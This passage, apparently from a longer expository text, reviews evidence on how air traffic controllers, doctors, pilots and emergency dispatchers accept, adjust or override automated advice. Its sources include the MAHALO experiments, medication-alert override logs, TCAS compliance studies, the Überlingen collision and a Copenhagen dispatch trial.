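The replay experiments had left open whether controllers would still prefer their own style if a computer had to generate the advice. The European project MAHALO examined this question, and also whether explaining a solution could make up for its being unfamiliar. Westin and colleagues tested both ideas on the 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden who had solved 36 conflicts by hand some weeks before. They excluded two people with faulty data, which left 18 controllers in Italy, with about 21 years' experience on average, and 14 in Sweden, with about 17.

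In the main experiment, a program handled the routine traffic and proposed a turn whenever it detected a conflict. The controllers could execute the turn as proposed or change it, and those in Sweden could also reject it. The experiment used two conflicts, with aircraft converging at 68 degrees in one and 134 degrees in the other. Each controller completed 18 runs, facing each conflict once for every combination of three kinds of advice and three levels of explanation.

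The researchers first tried to produce both personal and group advice with a neural network that learned from examples. The network received pictures of the solution space display, the diagram of safe and unsafe headings that controllers had used at Shannon, and learned to predict the turn a controller would choose. It sorted each situation into one of 16 categories, mostly five-degree bands, such as a right turn of 11 to 15 degrees.

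Training networks on controllers' solutions worked for a group because the researchers could pool everyone's solutions. They had 720 examples for the Italian group model and 1,296 for the Swedish one, which also used the Italian data. Each controller had supplied only 36 solutions, with just six for any one conflict, and networks trained on so few examples performed poorly. The researchers therefore wrote the personal advice themselves, after looking for a consistent pattern in each controller's six solutions to a conflict.

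The optimised advice came from a standard method in which nearby aircraft repel one another, rather like electric charges, and the destination attracts them. The advice did not take the controllers' habits into account. A learning program adjusted the method's settings, chiefly how far ahead to act and how much separation to aim for, to keep aircraft apart with the smallest deviation from their routes. Because the researchers gave the program different options in the two countries, it set a much larger target separation in Sweden than in Italy.

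### What the controllers preferred

No kind of advice consistently did best. Westin and colleagues graded responses on a scale from "accept" to "reject" and did not report a single acceptance rate, so the table gives the typical response.

| Simulation and conflict | Typical response | Highest ratings of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Accepted optimised advice as given; nudged personal and group advice | Optimised |
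| Italy, 134° | No reliable difference | Depended on the explanation |
| Sweden, 68° | Accepted personal advice as given; often nudged optimised advice; often nudged or adjusted group advice | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, 134° | Accepted personal and group advice as given; often nudged or adjusted optimised advice | Personal and group |

The distances show the same pattern. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers departed from the separation in the optimised advice by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for personal advice. In Sweden the order was reversed, with 2.02 nautical miles for optimised advice and 0.70 for personal advice, but the differences between individual pairs were not statistically significant.

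The personal advice may have been weak, which could explain part of this, because most controllers had been inconsistent when working by hand and there was often no firm pattern to copy. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers who saw only the proposed turn rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice. Across the experiment, controllers generally accepted most readily the kinds of advice they considered most like what they would have done. That fits the theory of strategic conformance, but controllers gave these ratings just after responding, and someone who has accepted a turn may be inclined to say that they would have chosen it.

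The evidence for personal advice is weaker than the project's conclusions imply. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but when they compared acceptance grades pair by pair, only two differences were statistically significant after correction. Neither involved personal advice. Swedish controllers favoured optimised over group advice in one conflict and the reverse in the other. Personal advice did better than the alternatives only on ratings of agreement and some secondary measures in Sweden.

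### When explanation backfires

At the lowest level of explanation, the controller saw a line showing the new heading. The middle level added the diagram of safe and unsafe headings. The highest level added a sentence about the solution, including how far apart the aircraft would pass. The researchers expected more explanation to increase acceptance, particularly of unfamiliar advice.

It had no significant overall effect on any measure, and the results tended in the opposite direction. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, agreement with group advice rose as the explanation became more detailed, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell.

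Westin and colleagues think that the explanation helped controllers notice when they disagreed with the advice. A plain line might look acceptable to a controller who likes aircraft to pass 6 miles apart. Once the screen shows that the turn will keep them 10.5 miles apart, the same controller can see that a smaller turn would do. The controller then changes the advice because they understand it better, and a designer who judged the explanation by how often controllers accepted the advice would wrongly count it as a failure.

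To test this account, the researchers split the controllers into two halves by how close their usual separation had been to the distance in the optimised advice. In the Italian 134-degree conflict with the fullest explanation, the half whose usual separation was closer typically left the proposed separation unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by 2.57 miles. In the corresponding Swedish condition, both halves reduced the separation, by 1.05 and 3.24 miles.

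These comparisons are suggestive, but with seven measures, four conflicts and three levels of explanation, the researchers could have made 84 of them, and about four would look significant by chance. They report eleven significant results, ten in the expected direction. That is more than chance would usually produce, though measures taken from the same people tend to be correlated.

The timing of the advice differed as well as the separation. The optimised advice appeared about 20 seconds into the scenario in Italy and 96 to 114 seconds in Sweden, later than most of the personal advice. Swedish controllers may have had more time to form a plan before the advice appeared. An experiment that varied the separation and kept the timing fixed could distinguish between these explanations.

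Controllers who tightened the turn and still kept the 5-mile minimum probably saved the airline some fuel, so the Swedish changes hardly seem like a loss.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, drew twenty guidelines from the project. They recommend separation distance as a setting to personalise, and say that advice should arrive before the controller has decided what to do. They warn against making imitation the main aim, because a system that copies a controller could also copy inefficient habits. They also argue that a system needs no transparency as long as it is "doing the right thing". But controllers need some way to know whether it is, and this experiment compared styles of advice without testing whether controllers could spot faulty advice.

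### A compromise between habit and efficiency

A system can recommend a compromise between a controller's usual solution and the most efficient one. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* describes how Guleria and colleagues generated several solutions between the two. They scored each for efficiency and for conformance to the controller's usual solution, then chose the one with the highest weighted total.

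Suppose that a controller would normally turn an aircraft 25 degrees and that the fastest safe solution is a turn of 12 degrees. With invented scores and equal weights, the calculation might look like this:

| Turn | Conformance | Efficiency | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25° | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 18° | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 12° | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The program would recommend 18 degrees. Westin proposed starting with familiar advice and gradually improving it, and a designer could do this by increasing the weight on efficiency over time.

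Controllers who compared the three kinds of advice liked the conformal advice best, followed closely by the balanced advice, and liked the purely efficient advice less. If this ranking holds more widely, a designer could gain some efficiency with only a small loss of acceptance. The survey gives only the order, without acceptance rates, so the size of that loss is unclear.

Experience may also affect how much conformance matters. In an earlier study by the same group, one controller was highly consistent and accepted a colleague's solution only when it looked identical to their own. The other, who had less radar experience, sometimes adopted the colleague's solution because it seemed more efficient. Two people are too few to establish a rule, but the contrast suggests that advice tailored to the individual might suit established controllers better than newcomers. Tailoring would also take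 a lot of data, since the group recorded more than 570 conflicts to model these two people, and the models could predict only heading changes.

### Advice that interrupts a plan

Few experiments measure what happens to air traffic after someone rejects advice. *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports one that did, held at Delft University of Technology with 18 students and staff who had studied air traffic control but were not controllers. The researchers excluded two participants who performed much worse than the rest and analysed the other 16.

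Depending on the run, the program intervened after a participant had made one, two or three decisions that solved one conflict but created another. It then offered its own solutions for 30 seconds. If a participant neither accepted nor rejected a solution within 15 seconds, the computer carried it out. The researchers counted these expired advisories separately, and participants accepted about 85 per cent of all advisories. That is well above the 46 per cent in the NASA simulation, but these participants were novices doing a simplified task, and they received the advice just after their own decisions had created new conflicts.

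The advice helped. When the program stepped in after a single bad decision, participants had fewer conflict alerts and gave fewer heading instructions than when they worked alone. But they did not report a lower overall workload. Mental demand was slightly lower in these runs, but effort and frustration were higher.

Rejecting advice seems to have led to more conflicts. The program created three extra conflicts when it ran the traffic by itself. Participants created about eight when the program stepped in after one bad decision, and IJtsma and colleagues attribute most of the difference to rejected advice. Two aircraft came closer than 5 miles only once in the experiment, also after a rejection.

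Some of those extra conflicts were deliberate, though. Participants would turn an aircraft to resolve the immediate conflict, knowing that the new course would cause another later, and plan to turn it again before then. The program did not account for the planned second turn, so it counted the first as a mistake and proposed something else. A count of new conflicts therefore overstates the harm from rejecting the program's advice.

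This also complicates the idea of conformance. The researchers had based the program on controllers' best practices, such as turning the slower of two crossing aircraft behind the faster one. Its advice therefore resembled good human technique but could still clash with what a particular controller was doing at the time. Even a perfect record of a controller's habits would not show what that controller had just decided to do.

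Newer tools deal with part of the timing problem. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tests each proposed manoeuvre as if it started immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds. The program treats the manoeuvre as conflict-free only if all three versions are, and recalculates after 30 seconds. A controller can therefore take some time to read the advice and still use it safely. However, the check covers the aircraft's position and doesn't detect whether the controller has meanwhile thought of another solution.

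### How controllers respond to wrong advice

A tool that raises acceptance is an improvement only if operators still reject its mistakes. The FAA test offers some evidence on this because its software had a flaw. The rules for cruising altitudes normally put westbound flights at even thousands of feet and eastbound flights at odd thousands. The program did not apply them, so the altitude it ranked first was sometimes wrong for the aircraft's direction.

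Hah and colleagues report that controllers chose a different altitude whenever the computer recommended a wrong one. In one timed case, the controller opened the menu, found a wrong altitude at the top, switched to a list of altitudes 13.5 seconds later and sent a suitable one after 32 seconds. The researchers estimate that correct advice would have saved about 20 seconds. A mistake like this would more than cancel the 15 seconds saved by accepting a good recommendation in the earlier worked example.

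The controllers were right to reject this advice, and their rejection shows that they were reading it. The error was easy to catch because any controller knows the rule and can apply it at a glance. An error in the predicted path of a climbing aircraft would be much harder to see. A diagram of safe headings might not show it if the software drew the diagram from the same faulty prediction.

In NASA's fourth stage, traffic was twice the normal level, and the computer sent its own solutions to aircraft if the solutions stayed within limits, such as a delay of less than 90 seconds. When a conflict was three minutes away, a separate program displayed an emergency turn, which it sent at two minutes. Controllers could block the computer from sending anything to a particular aircraft. In *Controller Inhibition of Automated Conflict Resolutions in a Maximum NextGen Condition*, Hunt, Homola and colleagues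 examined when the five controllers used this veto.

Controllers vetoed the computer's advice in 51 conflicts, seven of them at an experimenter's suggestion. Two controllers accounted for 40 of these vetoes. In 19 of those 40, the controller then waited, apparently having judged that the aircraft would pass safely without any instruction, and in 16 the controller changed an altitude instead. Controllers often seem to have wanted to spare aircraft unnecessary turns. Among the three controllers who seldom used the veto, none of the conflicts they waited out ended with aircraft too close together, which suggests that they had correctly recognised false alarms.

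These vetoes cover only the cases in which a controller acted, so they may make the controllers' judgement look better than it was. If a controller failed to notice a needless turn, the computer would have sent it. To learn how often that happened, the researchers would have had to work out which of the unblocked solutions were unnecessary.

None of this shows how often professional controllers follow wrong advice. Outside air traffic control, researchers have measured this by planting errors or using cases with known answers. In Berger and colleagues' data, the rate was 20 per cent when person and computer disagreed. Controllers might do better because they are experts who practise the task daily, or worse because they have only seconds to decide.

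Researchers could plant errors in a controller simulation, but they would need many decisions to measure precisely how often controllers follow wrong advice. The 32 controllers in the MAHALO analysis responded to 576 advisories. If 5 per cent of these had been wrong, the controllers would have had about 29 errors to catch. Even if they had caught all 29, the true rate of following wrong advice could still have been as high as 10 per cent, and higher if some controllers are much more careful than others.

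Researchers could estimate more precisely how often controllers follow wrong advice by planting more errors, but controllers would soon notice that the tool was unreliable and check it more closely. An experiment with frequent errors would therefore probably underestimate how often controllers would follow a rare one.

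## Records of tools in daily use

Logs of tools in daily use cover far more decisions than any experiment with planted errors. A large hospital can record more than a hundred thousand alerts a year, answered by doctors treating real patients. Medicine has by far the most data of this kind. Aviation has fewer records, in which pilots often fail to follow a system they are required to obey.

### How a prescribing alert works

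Suppose a doctor orders ampicillin for a patient whose record lists an allergy to penicillin. The hospital's software checks the order against the recorded allergies, finds a match and interrupts the order with an alert window. In *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, Topaz, Seger and colleagues describe such a system at two large hospitals in Boston. The window showed the allergen, the drug, how closely the two matched and, if known, the patient's past reaction. The doctor could cancel the order, or override the alert and type a reason.

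In effect, the alert recommends not prescribing the drug. The strength of that advice depends on the match.

| Match | Example | Share of Boston alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite (the same drug) | Levofloxacin for a patient allergic to levofloxacin | 12.2% | 74.6% |
| Probable (the same group of drugs) | Levofloxacin for a patient allergic to ciprofloxacin | 74.8% | 89.1% |
| Possible (a related group) | Cephalexin for a patient allergic to penicillin | 13.0% | 80.7% |

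Most alerts were for a drug related to one on the patient's allergy list. Many of the listed reactions were side effects such as nausea or stomach upset, and only about a third were of a kind that might involve the immune system.

Similar software warns doctors about harmful drug combinations, duplicate prescriptions, unusual doses, and drugs that are risky for old people or patients with weak kidneys. Doctors can usually dismiss these alerts with a click or two, although some hospitals have tried alerts that block the order.

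Counting override clicks overstates how often doctors reject the advice. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that common reasons for overriding alerts about drug combinations included "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust dose as recommended". A doctor who prescribes both drugs and orders the recommended blood tests has done much of what the alert advised, but the log records an override.

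### Override rates and experts' verdicts

Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. The average override rate ranged from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent across the studies. In many of them, pharmacists or doctors also checked patients' records to judge whether each override was appropriate. The share they approved ranged from 29.4 to 100 per cent.

| What the alert warns about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
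|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Combination of drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Weak kidneys | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |
| Old age | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |

These are the lowest and highest results, and they don't quite match the review's own list of studies. In that list, the highest share of appropriate overrides for drug combinations is 84 per cent, and the lowest share for kidney alerts is 12 per cent.

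The ranges are so wide partly because each research team wrote its own criteria. Reviewers within a team agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.97 (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But two studies of intensive care units, conducted at almost the same time in 2016, had very different results. Reviewers in one judged 0 per cent of overrides of drug-combination alerts to be appropriate, and reviewers in the other judged 82 per cent to be. Doctors in intensive care are unlikely to differ that much, so the two teams probably used very different standards.

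Comparing types of alert is safer within one study. The review includes a study by Nanji and colleagues of outpatient prescribing between 2009 and 2011. Multiplying the percentage of alerts overridden by the percentage of those overrides that were inappropriate gives the number of inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
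|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Combination of drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Weak kidneys | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but the reviewers approved nearly all of the allergy overrides and hardly any of the kidney ones. A hospital with these results would need better allergy alerts, and its doctors would need to give kidney alerts more attention. Override rates alone would not show this difference.

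The percentages of overrides that were appropriate are based only on rejected alerts, so they leave out alerts that doctors wrongly obeyed. For example, they exclude cases where a doctor obeyed an alert based on a mistaken allergy record and the patient went without the best antibiotic.

Inappropriate overrides can number in the thousands even when they are a small share of the total. AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US health research agency, summarises a study of more than 150,000 allergy alerts in one American health system. Clinicians overrode 81 per cent of the alerts for hospital patients and 77 per cent of those for outpatients, and independent reviewers considered more than 96 per cent of the overrides appropriate. If that rate held across roughly 120,000 overrides, up to about 4,800 would have been inappropriate.

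*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where doctors overrode 95.2 per cent of 4.4 million alerts between June 2015 and December 2017. Two pharmacists examined 307 of the overrides and approved 79.5 per cent of them, but only 62 per cent of those for allergies already on record and 43 per cent of those for newly recorded allergies.

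The pharmacists examined similar numbers of most types of alert, although warnings about duplicate drugs made up almost 80 per cent of all those issued. Weighting each type by its real frequency raises the share of appropriate overrides to about 87 per cent. This estimate is rough because it depends mainly on 37 duplicate-drug warnings.

Many of the duplicate warnings were probably just a nuisance. A doctor who wanted to prescribe 9 milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, had to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could treat each extra strength as a duplicate. The software generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs doctors ordered for patients on the wards.

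### Boston and Birmingham

Doctors at the Boston hospitals overrode 83.3 per cent of drug allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6 per cent in 2013. Topaz and colleagues analysed 611,192 alerts from that decade, leaving out the rarer kinds.

A rise in the share of alerts caused by opioid painkillers may explain a small part of the increase. Opioids caused 39 per cent of allergy alerts at one of the hospitals in 2002 and 48 per cent in the later study, and doctors overrode opioid alerts more often than most other alerts. This nine-point rise would have raised the overall override rate by only about half a point. Most of the increase must have another explanation, such as growing weariness with alerts or allergy lists that filled up with outdated entries.

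The Boston doctors were reading the alerts. Percocet is a painkiller that combines the opioid oxycodone with paracetamol. When doctors prescribed a different opioid, hydromorphone, to patients listed as allergic to Percocet, they overrode 94.5 per cent of nearly 16,000 alerts. They overrode only 37.1 per cent of about 1,500 alerts when prescribing Percocet's own ingredients to such patients. If they had been clicking without looking, the two rates would have been similar.

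A newer log from Birmingham, Alabama, shows much less sign that prescribers read the alerts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) analysed 101,492 drug allergy alerts from one hospital in 2023 in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent of them.

Most of these overrides were probably harmless, because in 70 per cent of cases the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52 per cent they had received it after the allergy was recorded. An earlier dose is a useful clue, though not proof, that the patient tolerated the drug, but the alerts were not designed to use it. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could perhaps safely suppress between 52 and 70 per cent of its allergy alerts.

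In practice, prescribers treated all the alerts alike. If they had been weighing each one, they should have accepted more when the patient had never received the drug, but they accepted only slightly more, 1.2 per cent against 1.0 per cent when the patient had received it. They accepted 1.5 per cent of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 1.1 per cent of the others. With so many alerts, even these small differences are statistically significant.

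Masud and colleagues suggest that overriding may have become automatic. Physicians at the hospital told them informally that they often knew when an alert was coming and picked a meaningless reason to get past it. But the two logs come from different hospitals with different software, so they do not show that doctors in general read alerts less carefully than they did ten years earlier.

Even the Birmingham alerts may have been worthwhile. Prescribers accepted 1,074 of them in a year, about one for every 94 they overrode. If a few of those acceptances prevented a severe allergic reaction, the hospital might reasonably tolerate many needless alerts. The log does not include outcomes for the patients whose doctors changed the order, so it is not enough to determine whether the alerts were worthwhile.

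All these alerts came from fixed rules, which match one list against another. A machine-learning model that estimates a patient's risk from many measurements could produce fewer false alarms, but doctors would find its warnings harder to check quickly. Override rates for rule-based alerts are therefore a poor guide to how doctors will treat such a model.

### Advisories that pilots must follow

Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. It tracks nearby aircraft and alerts the pilots when one becomes a potential threat. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend, level off or otherwise control vertical speed. Its calculations are based on the pilot reacting within 5 seconds.

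A resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction, according to *AIRHILT* (2025), a paper on software for detecting conflicts. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) states that American rules allow pilots to decline an advisory only if they believe that following it would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep safely clear of it. Pilots still control the aircraft, however, so data are needed to show whether they comply.

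In a study for EUROCONTROL, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They analysed 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds and scored the pilots' responses in two ways. Method A checks whether the aircraft reached the required vertical speed, while Method B checks only whether it did what was physically achievable in the time.

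Take an aircraft that is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS tells its pilots to climb at 1,500. Eight seconds later, the pilots have had 5 seconds to react and 3 seconds to manoeuvre. At the standard acceleration, vertical speed changes by about 483 feet per minute every second, and Method B allows a tolerance of 300 feet per minute. The target is then

−2,000 + (3 × 483) − 300 = −851 feet per minute

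If the aircraft is still descending at 500 feet per minute at that moment, Method B counts the pilots as following the advisory, because they have slowed the descent by more than the target requires. Method A counts the response as opposite, because the aircraft is descending when it should be climbing.

| | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
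|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 37.9% | 55.1% | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Right direction but too weak | Not counted separately | Not counted separately | 31.4% | 28.4% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |

The figures for opposite responses come from SKYbrary's summary of the study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*. Michalski and Drozdowski think Method A may count too many responses as opposite, but they wanted recordings from the aircraft to decide which method is better. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends that airlines use Method B.

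Under Method B, at least 86 per cent of pilots were responding in the right direction after 8 seconds. Most of the non-compliance in Europe therefore looks like slow or timid responses, and outright refusal seems fairly uncommon. Pilots did worse with advisories to climb or descend, which require a bigger change than levelling off, and followed at most a third of them correctly, whichever method the researchers used.

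Londner and Moss, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, analysed a much larger set of 80,955 American encounters from 2008 to 2016 that began with an advisory to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds. Pilots met this lenient standard 56 per cent of the time.

The response rate depended strongly on the situation. At large airports, aircraft often approach parallel runways side by side, close enough to set off TCAS while the crews can see each other's aircraft. Londner and Moss also looked at whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's vertical direction, for example by telling a descending aircraft to climb. They report the response rates for advisories that did, and the rates for the others can be calculated from their totals.

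| | Advisory reversed the aircraft's direction | Advisory did not |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching parallel runways | 7% | About 82% |
| Elsewhere | 47% | About 68% |

The 7 per cent is easy to understand, because a TCAS climb advisory on final approach generally means abandoning the landing. IATA advises crews to go around whenever they receive one in landing configuration. Pilots who can see the other aircraft on its own approach have a good reason to continue the landing, and in the United States they are allowed to.

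The 82 per cent is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems. An aircraft coming in to land is already descending, often faster than 400 feet per minute, so if TCAS tells its pilots to descend, they can meet the researchers' definition of a response without doing anything.

Londner and Moss cite an earlier analysis in which 51 per cent of American advisories occurred when the aircraft were safely separated in altitude by 500 feet. Many of the pilots who did not respond may therefore have been in no danger. But when Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters, they estimated a higher risk of near collision using a realistic response rate for each situation than using the same average rate throughout. The risk was higher because pilots were least likely to respond in the kinds of encounter where responding would have helped most.

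Repeated advisories are unlikely to be the main reason airline pilots in Europe respond poorly. Michalski and Drozdowski's data contain one first advisory for about every 7,000 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every nine years, whereas the average patient in the Birmingham log set off 11 allergy alerts. European pilots may respond slowly because they have hardly any practice. American pilots who regularly land on parallel runways may see far more advisories.

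### A tool that controllers kept for its other uses

The US controllers' conflict tool URET shows that operators can use a tool constantly while ignoring the advice it was built to give. URET warned of predicted conflicts and could check a proposed route change for new ones. Controllers used it mainly for flight strips and route changes, so adoption was high but acceptance of the conflict advice was low. They still benefited, because an electronic list of flights is easier to keep up to date than paper strips. Keystroke logs would have made URET look successful, because they would have recorded heavy use but not that controllers were rejecting its help with conflicts.

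### What frequent rejection does to a safety tool

Researchers often say that operators who see many useless alerts stop paying attention, so they miss the useful ones, lose time dismissing the rest and eventually switch the tool off. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

**Alert fatigue.** *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) notes that doctors who tire of one type of alert may also respond less to other types. The usual evidence for alert fatigue is a correlation. In Boston, for example, doctors overrode 77.4 per cent of first-time alerts and 89.7 per cent of repeated ones.

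That difference could arise without any fatigue. Suppose 100 patients each set off an alert, and the doctors override 77 because they know the patient tolerates the drug. In the other 23 cases they cancel the order. Only the 77 patients taking the drug are likely to set off the same alert again, and the doctors will override it for the same good reason. The override rate for repeated alerts could then approach 100 per cent, even though every doctor had read every alert carefully.

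A hospital could test whether exposure to alerts itself causes the decline by giving some randomly chosen doctors fewer alerts and comparing how both groups respond to the same important ones. Without such a comparison, alert fatigue is only a plausible explanation of the logs. The uniform clicking in Birmingham fits that explanation better than the Boston figures do.

Doctors dismiss some alerts that matter. In five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, researchers looked for harm from drugs after inappropriate overrides, and the review lists all five as finding an increase. Masud and colleagues cite a study in which inappropriate overrides were associated with a sixfold higher risk of harm.

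This too is a correlation. Very ill patients take more drugs, set off more alerts and suffer more side effects whether or not their doctors follow the alerts, and researchers can only partly adjust for these differences. Severe harm may also be rare. Légat and colleagues found only one study of what happened to patients after doctors overrode allergy alerts, and it found few resulting injuries.

The logs also do not show that the useless alerts caused doctors to miss the useful ones. A doctor may override a correct kidney alert because of the fifty false alarms before it or because of a misjudgment about that patient, and the log would look the same in both cases.

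The link between ignoring an advisory and danger is clearer for TCAS. Londner and Moss varied only whether the pilots responded, so not responding caused the higher collision risk in their simulations. The radar data are consistent with this result, since aircraft whose pilots responded passed each other with more vertical distance.

**Lost time.** Dismissing an alert takes time, but it is hard to know how much because few logs record how long the window stayed open. If each of the 4.2 million overrides in Riyadh took 3 seconds, doctors spent about 3,500 hours on them in 31 months. That is about 110 hours a month across two hospitals, less than one full-time job. The interruption to a doctor's train of thought may matter more than the lost seconds, but logs don't record it.

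Operators and managers sometimes turn off unwanted alerts. The Riyadh hospitals had an alert that suggested switching a patient from injections to tablets. Doctors overrode it 97.8 per cent of the time, and the hospitals deactivated it after less than a year. Alsaidan and colleagues do not report why, so the high override rate may not have been the reason. Pharmacists reviewed 18 of the overrides and approved all of them, so the hospitals probably lost little by turning the alert off.

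In aviation the motive is clearer. TCAS has a mode that warns of nearby traffic but gives no instructions. According to Michalski and Drozdowski, pilots typically switch to it for short periods on parallel approaches, where they can see the other aircraft and want to avoid unnecessary advisories. The researchers did not count how often this happens. They left out short periods and low altitudes because they were looking for aircraft without protection at other times. They found that 0.6 per cent of airline flights were in the warning-only mode, and they believe the crew had selected it by mistake in most of these cases. On another 1.4 per cent, TCAS was out of service, switched off or not installed.

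*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that nuisance alerts in TCAS have been hard to reduce without making the system less safe, because even a small change requires extensive analysis. The designers of its successor, ACAS X, accounted for nuisance alerts from the start by having a computer search for the best balance between safety and unnecessary alerts.

### The collision at Überlingen

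On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The controller had noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew obeyed TCAS, but the Russian crew followed the controller and continued to descend.

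Germany's accident investigators listed the Russian crew's descent against the advisory among the immediate causes, along with the controller's late instruction. The advisory was correct, because the two aircraft would have moved apart if both crews had followed TCAS. Having only the cargo crew follow it was more dangerous than if the other aircraft had been a passive obstacle, because the cargo crew were relying on that aircraft to climb.

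At Überlingen, the Russian crew had seconds to choose between contradictory instructions from TCAS and the controller, and the rules of the time were less clear about which should prevail. They followed the controller, whereas the Vincennes crew had earlier overruled a correct computer on their own judgement. Überlingen was therefore a conflict between instructions rather than a case of alert fatigue. *AIRHILT* cites the collision as the reason TCAS must always take precedence over the controller.

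### What the logs leave out

Logs rarely contain a reliable reason for a rejection, even when the software has a field for one. In Riyadh, doctors chose the option "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7 per cent of overrides. They typed a reason for only 13,461 of the 4.2 million, and 68 per cent of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". The European radar study did not examine pilots' reasons. The American radar data did not include controllers' instructions, so analysts could not distinguish a pilot who had received conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS, as at Überlingen, from one who had simply ignored TCAS.

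The selective labels problem applies to logs too, because they contain only the result of what the operator did. Radar shows how far apart two aircraft passed after the pilots ignored an advisory, but not how far apart they would have passed if the pilots had followed it. The other aircraft may have manoeuvred, and TCAS may have changed its advice. Michalski and Drozdowski found cases in which vertical separation shrank significantly after a poor response, but too few to draw statistical conclusions.

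Finally, the operator may not have noticed the recommendation, or may have done what it said for another reason. A doctor who closes an alert window by reflex has responded to the alert without reading it. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) summarises the first edition of the European study, in which about two thirds of the advisories told pilots to level off. These advisories often occur when two aircraft are climbing or descending quickly towards cleared altitudes 1,000 feet apart. Pilots in that situation were about to level off anyway, so some who appear on radar to have obeyed TCAS may only have been following their original clearance.

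## Trials that measured outcomes

A log records only what happened after the operator's actual decision. To find out whether operators lose anything by rejecting advice, researchers can show the advice in randomly chosen cases and hide it in the rest. Medical researchers have done this with emergency calls, chest X-rays, clinic visits and prescriptions.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops at home, the dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says before sending the right vehicles and talking the caller through chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analysed the words spoken and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. Once the probability passed a threshold, an alert could appear on the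 dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a doctor-staffed vehicle at once.

The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019. Each time the software flagged a call, the alert was randomly either shown to the dispatcher or withheld. Of the 5,242 calls randomised, 654 were confirmed cardiac arrests that met the trial's other criteria.

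| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet the software flagged 85.0 per cent of the 1,110 arrests in the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent.

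The alerts could help only with arrests that the software flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5 per cent of those unaided, probably because the same telling words helped both people and software. Following every alert would therefore have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points. The alerts raised it by 2.6 points, about a quarter of that maximum.

The trial was also too small to measure such an effect well. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it to detect a difference of 10 points, which is more than the alerts could have produced. A rough calculation from their counts puts the effect between a loss of about 2 points and a gain of about 7. The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without alerts, so anything they learned from the alerts could have improved their performance on the other calls and made the difference look smaller.

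Dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest on average 20 seconds after the alert appeared or, when the alert was hidden, 22 seconds after it would have appeared. Most of them seem to have kept questioning the caller until they were convinced, whether or not the alert was shown.

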